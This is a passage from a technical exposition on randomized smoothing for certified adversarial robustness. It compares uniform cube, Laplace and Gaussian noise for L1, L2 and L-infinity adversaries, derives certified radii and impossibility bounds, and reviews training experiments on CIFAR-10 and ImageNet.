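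The same shape is also preferable under other measures of spread. *Structure and Sensitivity in Differential Privacy* (2018) cites a proof by Wang that, for changes measured in the L1 norm, independent Laplace noise on each coordinate has the least entropy of any private mechanism. *Some Constructions of Private, Efficient, and Optimal K-Norm and Elliptic Gaussian Noise* (2023) shows that, in the K-norm mechanism, the norm induced by the possible changes is preferable to any other. So the natural guess that the noise should have the same shape as the adversary's ball is correct for pure privacy.

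### The worst ratio and the average rate

A majority vote requires less of the noise than pure privacy does. Pure privacy limits the largest rate at which the log-density changes as the noise starts to shift. For an even density, Φ(1/2) is the positive part of that rate, averaged over the noise, in the worst direction. So a steep drop in a low-probability region ruins the privacy guarantee but adds little to Φ(1/2).

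Among even densities with the same largest rate s, Laplace noise is the least favourable for the average because it has the highest possible Φ(1/2). The rate averages to zero over the noise, because the total probability stays at 1, so its positive part averages at most s/2. Under a shift along an axis, the rate for Laplace noise is 1/λ on one side of the origin and −1/λ on the other, so s = 1/λ and Φ(1/2) = 1/(2λ) = s/2.

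That comparison ignores how far the noise spreads. We can hold the entropy fixed by replacing each superlevel set of the Laplace density with a cube of the same volume, as in the construction behind the optimality theorem. In 3,072 dimensions the new density is proportional to exp(−1,132·‖x‖∞/λ). Its worst rate against an L1 adversary is 1,132/λ, more than a thousand times that of Laplace noise, so it is a terrible privacy mechanism. But a small shift along one axis changes the density only where that coordinate is the largest of the 3,072 in absolute value. The rate is positive with probability 1/6,144, and its positive part averages 0.18/λ, compared with 0.50/λ for Laplace noise. The cubical noise therefore certifies 2.7 times the radius that Laplace noise of the same entropy does near a tie.

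Uniform noise on a cube does not give pure privacy, because shifting the input shifts the cube, and the density ratio is infinite wherever the shifted cube extends beyond the original. It does satisfy the general definition with ε = 0 and a positive δ. For a cube of half-width λ, an L1 shift of size r moves at most a fraction r/(2λ) of the volume outside the original cube, so δ = r/(2λ) is enough.

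PixelDP's robustness test allows for a positive δ, since Lecuyer and colleagues also used it for Gaussian noise. In full, the test requires the top score to exceed e^(2ε) times every other score plus (1 + e^ε)·δ. With ε = 0 and the wrong classes grouped together, it reads ρ > (1 − ρ) + 2δ, or

r < 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

This is the tight certificate for the cube, so the test published in 2018 could already certify uniform noise without loss. But someone looking for a privacy mechanism would be unlikely to consider uniform noise, because at δ = 0.3, three answers in ten could reveal with certainty that a record had changed. A classifier with a vote of 0.9 can tolerate the same δ because it keeps its majority.

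### Shadows of equal volume

The cube's advantage comes from how slowly it covers new volume as it shifts along an axis. For a convex set of volume 1, this rate starts out equal to the area of the set's shadow along that axis. The table gives the rate in several dimensions.

| Dimension | Cube | Round ball | Cross-polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.21 |
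| 3,072 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 2.71 |

The last row is already close to the limits, which are 1, √e and e. For the cross-polytope, the rate is d/(d!)^(1/d), and Stirling's approximation gives the limit e.

We can explain the ranking by cutting each body into thin needles parallel to the shift. The volume equals the area of the shadow times the average needle length, so at volume 1 the rate is 1 divided by the average. Every needle in the cube has length 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the cross-polytope has a needle of length 1,132 between two opposite corners, but its average needle is only 0.37 long. A small shift exposes the same volume at the tip of every needle, long or short. The volume in the very long needles is therefore wasted, and the remaining needles have to be short and numerous, which makes the shadow large.

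An L1 adversary can choose any axis, and the Loomis–Whitney inequality (1949) limits how well any shape can do against all d of them. For any set S, the product of the areas of its d axis shadows is at least Vol(S)^(d−1), so if S has volume 1, at least one shadow has area 1 or more. A nonconvex set exposes at least as much area as its shadow, so the conclusion holds for it too. The unit cube attains this bound, which proves that the cube is optimal for uniform noise and the L1 ball without using surface energy.

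### Both certificates from the growth rate

The exact L1 certificates for Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise all follow from one theorem of Yang and colleagues. Suppose the noise coordinates are independent, each with density proportional to exp(−φ), where φ is even and convex. Then the certified L1 radius in any dimension d is the *ρ-quantile* of a single coordinate, meaning the value that the coordinate stays below with probability ρ.

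The derivation takes three steps.

1. The fastest growth occurs at a corner of the L1 ball, so the adversary moves along one axis, say the first. The log-density then changes at the rate φ′(x₁). Since φ is convex, this rate never decreases as x₁ rises, so a worst region of probability p is the half-space x₁ > t, where t is chosen to give it probability p.
2. When the noise shifts by a small amount r, this half-space gains probability r·m(t), where m is the density of one coordinate. Hence Φ(p) = m(t).
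3. The certified radius is the integral of dp/Φ(p) from 1 − ρ to 1/2. Changing the variable from p to t replaces dp with m(t)·dt, which cancels the denominator. What remains is the integral of dt from 0 to the ρ-quantile, which is the quantile itself.

This integral is generally only a lower bound on the radius, but here it is exact. The bound is attained by a base classifier that errs whenever the first coordinate of the noisy image exceeds some threshold. The half-space where it errs remains the worst case throughout the adversary's move, so its error grows at the maximum rate given by Φ until there is a tie.

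For Laplace noise, φ′ is 1/λ for every positive x₁. Any region of probability p ≤ 1/2 that lies on the positive side grows at the rate p/λ, and no region can grow faster. So

Φ(p) = p/λ and R = ∫ λ dp/p = λ·log(1/(2(1 − ρ))).

Because the rate is proportional to p, the largest possible error probability grows exponentially, doubling each time the input moves by another 0.69λ. A probability of 1% has to double 5.6 times before it reaches one half.

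For uniform noise on a cube of half-width λ, Φ is the rate at which an axis shift exposes new volume, as a share of the cube. So

Φ(p) = 1/(2λ) and R = 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

With uniform noise, the largest possible error grows linearly with the size of the shift, and at the same rate even if the classifier was right on every noisy copy before the shift. With Laplace noise, a perfect vote stays perfect under any shift, because regions with probability zero before the shift still have probability zero after it.

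Lee, Yuan and colleagues were the first to publish the certificate for the cube, in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They mainly wanted to certify discrete data against changes to a limited number of features, and used uniform noise as a warm-up example. They called the resulting radius "inadequate" because it cannot exceed the half-width of the cube. A year later, Yang and colleagues obtained the best L1 results of the time with the same certificate, as *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (2021) points out.

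### Radii at the same noise level

The table compares the certificates at the same σ, so λ = √3·σ for the cube and λ = σ/√2 for Laplace noise. It lists the certified L1 radius divided by σ.

| Vote ρ | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.346 | 0.253 | 0.158 |
| 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.524 | 0.361 |
| 0.80 | 1.039 | 0.842 | 0.648 |
| 0.90 | 1.386 | 1.282 | 1.138 |
| 0.95 | 1.559 | 1.645 | 1.628 |
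| 0.99 | 1.697 | 2.326 | 2.766 |

Uniform noise on the cube certifies the largest radius up to ρ ≈ 0.933, where Gaussian noise overtakes it. Laplace noise overtakes the cube at ρ ≈ 0.943 and the Gaussian at ρ ≈ 0.954. At ρ = 0.99, Laplace noise therefore certifies the largest radius, followed by the Gaussian and then the cube, which is the reverse of the order at ρ = 0.6.

When ρ is just above 1/2, the cube's certified radius is 2.45 times that of Laplace noise and 1.38 times that of Gaussian noise. When ρ is close to 1, Laplace noise does better. It would certify 6.3σ at the highest ρ that 100,000 samples can establish, whereas the cube's radius can't exceed 1.73σ.

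If σ were fixed and the base classifier labelled almost every noisy copy correctly, Laplace noise would be the better choice against an L1 adversary. Lee and colleagues' objection to the cube was reasonable if σ is taken as given.

### Choosing σ for each target radius

In practice, nobody has to keep σ fixed. Someone who wants to certify a particular radius R can try several noise levels and keep the one that works best. It then makes sense to turn the formulas round and ask how large a vote each noise needs to certify R:

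- Uniform noise on a cube needs ρ above 1/2 + R/(2√3·σ).
- Gaussian noise needs ρ above N(R/σ), where N is the standard Gaussian distribution function.
- Laplace noise needs ρ above 1 − ½·exp(−√2·R/σ).

| σ ÷ R | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | impossible | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| 1.00 | 0.789 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| 1.50 | 0.692 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
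| 2.00 | 0.644 | 0.691 | 0.753 |

The cube needs the smallest vote to certify a target radius R whenever σ is above about two thirds of R. At σ = R, an image whose vote lies between 0.79 and 0.84 gets a certificate only with the cube. Below σ = 0.58R, the cube can't certify the target radius, but with 100,000 samples Laplace noise can certify it at any σ above 0.16R.

Which noise certifies the larger radius therefore depends on how quickly the vote falls as the noise widens. Suppose an image has a vote of 0.999 under Laplace noise with σ = 0.25, which certifies an L1 radius of 1.10. A cube with the same σ and vote certifies only 0.43. But a cube with σ = 0.75 certifies 1.10 if the vote is at least 0.923, and one with σ = 1.0 does so if the vote is at least 0.818. If the base classifier can keep such a vote under noise three or four times as wide, the cube certifies at least the same radius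 as Laplace noise for this image. For images that are harder to classify, the vote under narrow noise is often low enough that the cube certifies a larger radius even with the same σ and vote.

For each type of noise, Yang and colleagues trained a network at seven noise levels between 0.15 and 1.50 and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius. For noises with cubical level sets, they added eight wider levels, up to σ = 3.5, because the original levels were too narrow to measure how well these noises perform at large radii. The largest L1 radius in their tables is 4.0, which uniform noise on a cube can certify only if σ exceeds 2.31. Even at that radius, it certified more images than Laplace noise on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

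The drawback of reporting the best result at each radius is that the curve combines several classifiers, while a user who deploys only one has to choose a single σ. Uniform noise on a cube then gives no image a certificate beyond 1.73σ, whereas Laplace noise could still give the easiest images much larger ones.

### The best possible noise at a fixed σ

Near a tie, no even noise can beat uniform noise on the cube at the same σ, because the earlier argument with lines parallel to an axis showed that the cube has the smallest possible Φ(1/2) for its σ. The comparison so far covers only three noises, so another might beat all of them in other cases.

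For votes further from a tie, a simple base classifier limits the L1 radius that any noise can certify. It looks at a single coordinate and errs whenever the noise in that coordinate exceeds a threshold t. A certificate that uses only ρ must hold for this classifier too, even though no real image classifier works this way. The classifier's error probability reaches 1/2 once the adversary has moved the coordinate by the distance from the median to the threshold. For even noise the median is 0, so the certified L1 radius cannot exceed the ρ-quantile of any coordinate. Heavy-tailed noise has large quantiles when ρ is near 1, but for moderate votes a fixed variance keeps the quantile small.

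To turn this into a number, suppose that the noise density is even and that its superlevel sets are convex. This covers Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and every density that decreases outwards and has crystal-shaped level sets. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, each coordinate then has a symmetric density with its peak at zero. In 1823 Carl Friedrich Gauss published an inequality for variables of this kind. If X has standard deviation σ, then

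P(|X| ≤ t) ≥ t/(√3·σ) for every t up to 2σ/√3.

When t is the ρ-quantile, the left side is 2ρ − 1. Rearranging gives

R ≤ t ≤ √3·σ·(2ρ − 1) for every ρ up to 5/6.

The right side equals the certified radius of uniform noise on a cube. So for every vote up to 5/6, not only for near-ties, no noise in this broad class certifies a larger L1 radius at the same σ. The cube's entries for σ ≥ R in the table of required votes are therefore the lowest possible for this class.

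When ρ is above 5/6, Gauss's inequality takes another form and gives an upper limit of 0.471σ/√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the limit is 1.49σ, so another noise could beat the cube's 1.39σ by at most 8%. At ρ = 0.99 the limit is 4.71σ, well above both the cube's 1.70σ and the 2.77σ of Laplace noise.

These limits apply to certificates that use only ρ and allow any perturbation of the given size. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* obtains larger L1 certificates from the same classifiers and noise by also using the fact that valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1.

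## The L2 and L-infinity balls: spheres and an intractable polytope

Against an L2 adversary, the Wulff crystal is a round ball. Gaussian noise already has spherical level sets, so the theorem gives no reason to replace it. Other shapes do worse because an L2 adversary can move in whichever direction a shape is most exposed, and only the ball is equally exposed in every direction. A cross-polytope is most exposed along an axis, and a cube along its main diagonal, where its rate at volume 1 is √d. Near a tie, at equal σ in 3,072 dimensions, noise on the ball certifies about 1.8 times the L2 radius of noise on the cross-polytope and about 40 times that of noise on the cube.

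Cohen and colleagues showed that the perturbations Gaussian noise can certify form exactly an L2 ball, and they suspected that other noises would suit other Lp balls. Cube-shaped noise works well for the L1 ball. But the Wulff crystal for the L-infinity ball is too complicated to use in high dimensions, and even noise with exactly that shape would barely improve on Gaussian noise.

### Where the dual ball goes wrong

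An attack towards the corner (1, …, 1) of the L-infinity ball brightens every pixel by the same amount. The shapes compared here look the same from every corner, so this one direction is enough to compute Φ.

In two dimensions, the crystal and the dual of the adversary's ball are both the diamond, which had the lowest rate against this adversary. In three dimensions, the dual is the octahedron, but the crystal is the rhombic dodecahedron.

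The crystal is the sum of four segments, each a quarter of one of the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). Projected along (1, 1, 1), the first segment becomes a point. The other three each have length 1/√6 and lie at 60° to one another, so their sum is a regular hexagon of area √3/4. The crystal's rate is this area times the length of (1, 1, 1), or √3/4 · √3 = 3/4. The crystal has volume 1/4, and enlarging it to volume 1 multiplies all areas by 4^(2/3), which raises the rate to 1.890.

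The next table splits each rate into the surface area and the average weight per unit area. This is the same weight that defines the crystal, averaged over the eight corners of the adversary's cube.

| Shape of volume 1 | Surface area | Cost per unit area | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhombic dodecahedron (crystal) | 5.35 | 0.354 | 1.890 |
| Round ball | 4.84 | 0.433 | 2.094 |
| Octahedron (dual) | 5.72 | 0.433 | 2.476 |
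| Cube | 6.00 | 0.500 | 3.000 |

A face perpendicular to (1, 1, 0) has the lowest surface energy per unit area, because half of the corner directions run parallel to it and contribute nothing. All twelve faces of the dodecahedron are of this kind. The octahedron's faces are perpendicular to vectors such as (1, 1, 1), and no corner direction runs parallel to them. Their surface energy per unit area equals the sphere's average, but the octahedron has more surface than a sphere of the same volume, so its total surface energy is higher.

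In two dimensions, the sides of the dual ball are perpendicular to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also the orientations with the lowest surface energy. The dual ball is therefore the Wulff crystal in two dimensions, though not in three.

### The crystal in high dimensions

The Wulff crystal of the L-infinity ball in d dimensions is the zonotope of all 2^d vectors with entries 1 or −1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a sum of more than 10^924 segments, even after merging opposite pairs. Yang and colleagues call it a highly complex polytope that is hard to sample from, and they relate it to several open problems about polytopes.

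Using only the faces that add least to the rate per unit area doesn't work either. In every dimension, these faces are perpendicular to vectors with two entries of equal size and zeros elsewhere. A body with only such faces is the dodecahedron in three dimensions. In d dimensions, its rate at volume 1 is d·2^(1/d)/2, or about 1,536 in 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 91 for the round ball.

Yang and colleagues therefore use spherical level sets as a substitute. They first show that the crystal is never far from round. Their definition makes the crystal twice as large as it is here, and at that scale it contains the ball of radius 1/√2 and lies inside the ball of radius 1. The faces nearest the center have the lowest surface energy, and the farthest corners lie on the axes.

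The inner radius implies that surface has a weight of at least 0.354 per unit area, whichever way it faces. On a round ball, the average weight tends to 0.399 as the dimension grows. Since no body of the same volume has less surface area than a ball, the ball's rate is at most about 13% above the minimum in high dimensions.

The true gap is much smaller. Dividing the rates by √d makes them comparable across dimensions. The result tends to √e ≈ 1.65 for the ball and e·√(2/π) ≈ 2.17 for the cross-polytope, and equals √d for the cube. Yang and colleagues proved all three. They also obtained √e for the crystal, but by a calculation they label heuristic.

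Their calculation starts from the formula for the volume of a zonotope. If D is the determinant of a d-by-d matrix filled with random signs, the zonotope of the sign vectors has volume

2^(d²) · E|D| / d!.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that log |D| is approximately Gaussian when d is large. Yang and colleagues used this approximation to compute E|D|, although rare, very large determinants could change the average without changing the limiting distribution. They then treated the shadow of the crystal as if Gaussian vectors had generated it. Numerical checks at moderately large d agreed with both steps.

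A cruder estimate is enough to prove the limit. The best possible rate at volume 1 is d·Vol(W)^(1/d), which for this crystal equals

d · (E|D|/d!)^(1/d).

The root of order d makes any error in E|D| harmless if the error grows only like a power of d. The average of D² is exactly d!, so E|D| is at most √(d!). For the other side, Hölder's inequality gives

E|D| ≥ (E[D²])^(3/2) / (E[D⁴])^(1/2),

and Nyquist, Rice and Riordan published an exact formula for the fourth moment in 1954. With it, E|D| is at least √(d!) divided by about 0.26d. By Stirling's approximation, both bounds lead to the same limit, √e.

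The same bounds limit the gap at any particular dimension. If the random corners are replaced with random points on a sphere of radius √d, the formula gives the ball's rate instead of the crystal's, and the mean determinant is again at most √(d!). For d = 3,072, the two mean determinants therefore differ by a factor of at most 800. Taking the 3,072nd root reduces this factor to 1.0022, so the ball's rate is at most 0.22% above the best possible.

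### How much an ideal shape could gain

This result for equal volumes carries over to equal σ. Replacing the superlevel sets of any even density in 3,072 dimensions with balls of the same volume raises Φ(1/2) by at most 0.22%, and it cannot raise σ, because a ball has the smallest σ for its volume. Among noises with spherical level sets, the Gaussian is within 0.024% of the best at fixed σ. So near a tie, no even noise can certify an L-infinity radius more than about 0.25% larger than that of Gaussian noise with the same σ.

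A bad shape, by contrast, loses nearly everything. Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of σ·N⁻¹(ρ)/√d, which is its L2 radius divided by √d. For uniform noise on a cube, Yang and colleagues give

R = 2√3·σ·(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)).

The following radii come from their formulas at d = 3,072, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99.

| Noise | Shape of level sets | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Ball | 0.042 |
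| Laplace | Cross-polytope | 0.030 |
| Density ∝ exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | Cube | 0.0022 |
| Uniform on a cube | Cube | 0.00076 |

On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the Gaussian radius is about eleven levels and the uniform cube's is a fifth of one level. Even a unanimous vote (ρ = 1) would give the cube a radius of only 0.00078.

The noise in the third row would be the choice under the argument from pure privacy, because its level sets have the same shape as the adversary's ball. Because of its tail, its certified radius at this vote is nearly three times that of uniform noise, but still only about a twentieth of the Gaussian radius.

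### Why the radius shrinks with the dimension

The L-infinity radius for Gaussian noise falls like 1/√d, even though Gaussian noise may be almost the best choice. With a vote of 0.99, guaranteeing robustness to an adversary who can change every pixel by 8 levels out of 255 requires σ ≈ 0.75 on a CIFAR-10 image and σ ≈ 5.2 on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. The latter is more than five times the full range of brightness.

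Kumar and colleagues have a short proof that noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates cannot avoid this dependence on d. It uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates of the noisy image and changes its answer when the sum passes a threshold. If the adversary raises every coordinate by r, the sum rises by r·d. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. By Chebyshev's inequality, the certified L-infinity radius is then at most

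σ / √(2(1 − ρ)d),

when the wrong classes count as one.

The bound holds for every symmetric noise with a continuous density, whether or not its coordinates are independent. If the noise brightened or darkened the whole image at once, its sum would vary much more and the attack along (1, …, 1) would be harder to exploit, but the adversary could choose another corner. For the corner given by a sign vector v, the relevant quantity is the variance of ⟨δ, v⟩, which always averages dσ² over all the corners. At least one corner must therefore have a variance no larger than dσ², and the argument works along that corner.

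At ρ = 0.99 and d = 3,072, the bound is 0.128σ, three times the Gaussian radius. If the noise density is even and has convex superlevel sets, Gauss's inequality lowers the bound to 0.085σ. So when the vote is lopsided, a different noise might double the radius, but it could not remove the factor 1/√d.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that uniform noise on a cross-polytope of radius b never certifies an Lp radius of 2b/d or more, and they describe this dependence on d as even worse than the cube's. The comparison is misleading because it holds b fixed, and a cross-polytope of radius b has σ ≈ √2·b/d, so its noise level falls as d rises. At fixed σ, the cross-polytope's bound is about √2·σ in every dimension, while the cube's is 2√3·σ/d^(1−1/p), which falls like 1/d for L-infinity.

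### The cotype theorem

Fixing σ is only an indirect way to keep the smoothed classifier accurate. Yang and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that replaces σ with a direct condition on what the noise preserves. It also allows the noise to vary with the input. A *smoothing scheme* assigns a distribution q_x to each input x, and they call it (ε, s, ℓ)-*useful* for a given norm if it satisfies two conditions:

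- **Robustness:** if a base classifier gives an answer with probability at least 1/2 + s under q_x, that answer keeps a probability of at least 1/2 under q_y for every y less than ε away from x.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, there is some region whose probabilities under the two distributions differ by at least ℓ.

The accuracy condition rules out noise so wide that distant inputs become impossible to tell apart. The theorem says that there are universal constants c and K such that, if s/ℓ < c,

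ε ≤ K·(s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C₂.

Here C₂ is the *cotype-2 constant* of the norm, a quantity from functional analysis. It is the smallest C for which

E‖±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C)·√(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²)

holds for every finite list of vectors, where the average is over random signs. For the L-infinity norm, take the d unit vectors along the axes. Every signed sum of them has norm 1, while the square root on the right is √d, so C₂ is at least √d. For the Lp norm with p > 2 the signed sums have norm d^(1/p), which gives C₂ ≥ d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p between 1 and 2, C₂ stays bounded as d grows. The theorem therefore implies that

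ε ≤ constant · min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

Gaussian noise reaches this order for every p ≥ 1. Changing the noise shape can improve the constant but not the dependence on the dimension d. The result means that no useful scheme for L1 or L2 has a radius that grows with d.

The proof turns smoothing into a question about maps between spaces.

1. Robustness implies that if x and y are within ε of each other, the total variation distance between q_x and q_y is at most 2s. This follows because the largest probability that a region can have under q_y is a concave function of its probability under q_x.
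2. Accuracy implies that if x and y are at least 1 apart, the total variation distance is at least ℓ. The map from x to q_x therefore keeps close inputs close and distant inputs distant.
3. Total variation is half the L1 distance between densities. Results of Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn convert such a map into a linear map from the original normed space to a space that behaves much like L1. The linear map distorts distances by a factor of at most a constant times (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε.
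4. In the target space, a random signed sum of vectors is typically as large as the root of the sum of their squares, up to a constant. Under L-infinity, a signed sum of the unit vectors is smaller than that by a factor of √d. A linear map between the two must therefore distort distances by at least a constant times √d, which forces ε to be small.

For images, the accuracy condition makes a change of size 1 in any single pixel detectable. When all d pixels change, the evidence grows in proportion to √d, so the change per pixel must be about √d times smaller to go undetected.

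The theorem covers a narrower range than Yang and colleagues suggest in their discussion. Their proof requires s/ℓ to be at most 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the proof directly covers only votes up to about 0.506. The argument from sums covers larger votes, but only at fixed σ.

They call the accuracy condition very mild because any region may be used to tell the two inputs apart. For L-infinity, however, the condition applies even to two images that differ in one pixel, which an image classifier has little need to distinguish. Enlarging a picture by a factor of k in each direction turns every original pixel into a block of k² equal ones. A base classifier can average each block, which reduces the noise by a factor of k, so it tolerates Gaussian noise k times as wide with the same vote. Since √d also grows by a factor of k, the certified L-infinity radius stays the same. This doesn't contradict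 the theorem, because the wider noise hides changes to single pixels and so violates the accuracy condition. How quickly the radius falls for real photographs depends on how much of their extra detail the classifier needs.

### Other impossibility results

Several groups reached related conclusions at about the same time. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that for p > 2 and a fixed gap between the top two classes, any noise that certifies an Lp radius ε for all base classifiers must have a variance of at least order d^(1−2/p)·ε² in 99% of the pixels. For L-infinity, σ must therefore grow like √d·ε. Yang and colleagues object that large noise is only indirect evidence of a useless classifier, which is why their own theorem includes an accuracy condition. The bound of Kumar and colleagues has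 explicit constants but assumes independent coordinates. Jamie Hayes also reported in 2020 that the certifiable radius vanishes in high dimensions as p increases. Wu and colleagues (2021) gave an upper limit on the L2 radius itself, which *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates as 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains about a fraction ρ of the noise. For Gaussian noise, this limit is about 5σ in every dimension, because the noise has a typical length of σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d. The actual Gaussian radius, σ·N⁻¹(ρ), does not depend on d either.

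Later methods try to avoid these limits by changing the assumptions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* proposes splitting an image into two smaller ones and smoothing each separately. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space, after removing features that carry little information about the data but that an adversary can exploit. Perturbations in the removed directions then have no effect, so the certified region can become much larger. Its L-infinity radius may not grow, however, because an adversary can still attack along (1, …, 1) if the projection keeps the average brightness. The same paper cites a finding by Súkeník and colleagues that noise which varies with the input, or has different widths in different directions, is also limited by high dimension.

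A more direct way to avoid the barrier is to collect more information than ρ, and double sampling with centre-weighted noise can in principle keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking with d. Yang and colleagues also mention the possibility of using the votes for many classes jointly. Their theorem concerns two-class problems, and they do not know whether an equally strong barrier exists for such a method. The theorem applies to current certificates because they use only the two leading classes.

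Discarding some of the noisy copies does not avoid the barrier. A system might keep only the copies that the base classifier labels with confidence, which can raise the winner's share of the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting this share into the Gaussian formula can produce a false certificate. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the filter keeps only noisy inputs below −1 or above 1, and the classifier labels them by sign. At the input −0.1, the winning label has 57.6% of the remaining votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. A valid certificate has to count the discarded copies in the total, which here gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

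## How much the shape matters for trained image classifiers

The radius formulas compare noises at a given vote, but the noise also affects the vote, because a network may learn to classify images more easily under one noise than another. Yang and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers under many noises and counted how many test images each could certify. Against an L1 adversary, uniform noise on a cube certified far more images than Laplace noise, but much of the gain seems to have come from easier training.

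### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 for ImageNet and Wide ResNet 40-2 for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues trained them on images with the same kind and level of noise that the smoothed classifier used. To certify a test image, they ran the network on 64 noisy copies to choose the label and on 100,000 copies to bound ρ, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate.

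The *certified accuracy* at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Each figure in the table is the best certified accuracy, in percent, over the noise levels tried. The Laplace figures come from Yang and colleagues' replication of Teng, Lee and Yuan's method.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
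| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 53 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

At radius 1, switching from Laplace to uniform noise raised certified accuracy by 9 percentage points on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. At radius 4, it added 11 points on ImageNet and 15 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so random variation in which images are in the test set shifts each CIFAR-10 figure by only about half a point.

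Stability training uses a loss that rewards the correct label on the clean image and, with six times the weight, penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on a noisy copy. On ImageNet at radius 4, stability training added 14 points to the result for uniform noise, more than the 11 points gained by changing the noise. Yang and colleagues' table doesn't include Laplace noise with stability training, so the third and sixth rows mix the effects of the noise and the training method.

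They also tried extra data on CIFAR-10, training one network first on a shrunken version of ImageNet and another also on 500,000 additional images with machine-generated labels. With stability training as well, these networks reached 33% and 31% at radius 4. Yang and colleagues report an advantage of over 30 points on CIFAR-10 at L1 radii of 1.5 and above, but that figure compares their best training methods and extra data with plain Laplace training. With plain training for both noises, the advantage at those radii was between 15 and 27 points.

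### Other densities and other adversaries

If the shape of the level sets matters most, other noises with cubical level sets should do about as well as uniform noise. Yang and colleagues tested an exponential density, proportional to exp(−‖x/λ‖∞^k), and a power law, proportional to (1 + ‖x/λ‖∞)^(−a). After tuning k and a, both roughly matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10, but neither beat it. The cubical noises did better than both an exponential density with cross-polytope level sets and a Pareto distribution drawn independently for each coordinate. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tails matter less than the shape.

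Against an L2 adversary on CIFAR-10, a power law with spherical level sets matched Gaussian noise after tuning, as the centre-weighted densities did.

Against an L-infinity adversary, noise with spherical level sets does better than noise with cubic or cross-polytope level sets. This agrees with the calculation that a ball is nearly as good as the Wulff crystal, but the crystal itself is intractable and can't be tested. For Gaussian noise, the L-infinity results add no information about the network, because they are the L2 results with every radius divided by √d. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has a certified L-infinity radius of 2/255 exactly when it has a certified L2 radius of 0.43.

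### Noise levels that only the cube received

The comparison with Laplace noise is less fair at large radii, because only the cubical noises were used at the higher levels, from σ = 1.75 to 3.5. With σ = 1.5, uniform noise on a cube can't certify an L1 radius above 2.6, so its results at radii 3 and 4 come entirely from those extra levels. The pre-trained models that Yang and colleagues released cover an even smaller range for Laplace and Gaussian noise, only up to σ = 1.25.

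Laplace noise might also have done better with wider noise levels. Certifying a radius of 4 with Laplace noise requires a vote above 0.988 at σ = 1.5 but only 0.901 at σ = 3.5, where the cube requires 0.830. Wider noise would also lower the votes, and the experiments do not show how many images would have cleared the lower threshold.

Uniform noise would probably have stayed ahead, since it needs the smaller vote at any σ above about two thirds of the radius and the convolutional networks learned it more easily. But the gaps at radius 4 may overstate its advantage. The gaps at radius 1 are more reliable, because the tested levels of every noise went up to 1.5 times that radius.

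### Better certificates or easier training?

To find out where the L1 gain came from, Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two simpler networks. One was fully connected, with hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units, and its architecture did not encode which pixels are neighbours. The other was AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

With the fully connected network, uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise gave the same clean accuracy (the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images) at the same σ, on both training and test images. Uniform noise still gave the highest certified accuracy, but its lead was smaller than with Wide ResNet. Since the noises were about equally easy to learn here, the remaining gain presumably came from the certificate. Equal clean accuracy doesn't quite establish this, because two classifiers can be right on equally many images but win the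 votes by different margins.

With AlexNet, uniform noise gave much higher clean accuracy than the other two noise shapes at the same σ, and its lead was larger with Wide ResNet. Higher clean accuracy means more images have a majority to certify, so an advantage in training adds to the advantage in the certificate.

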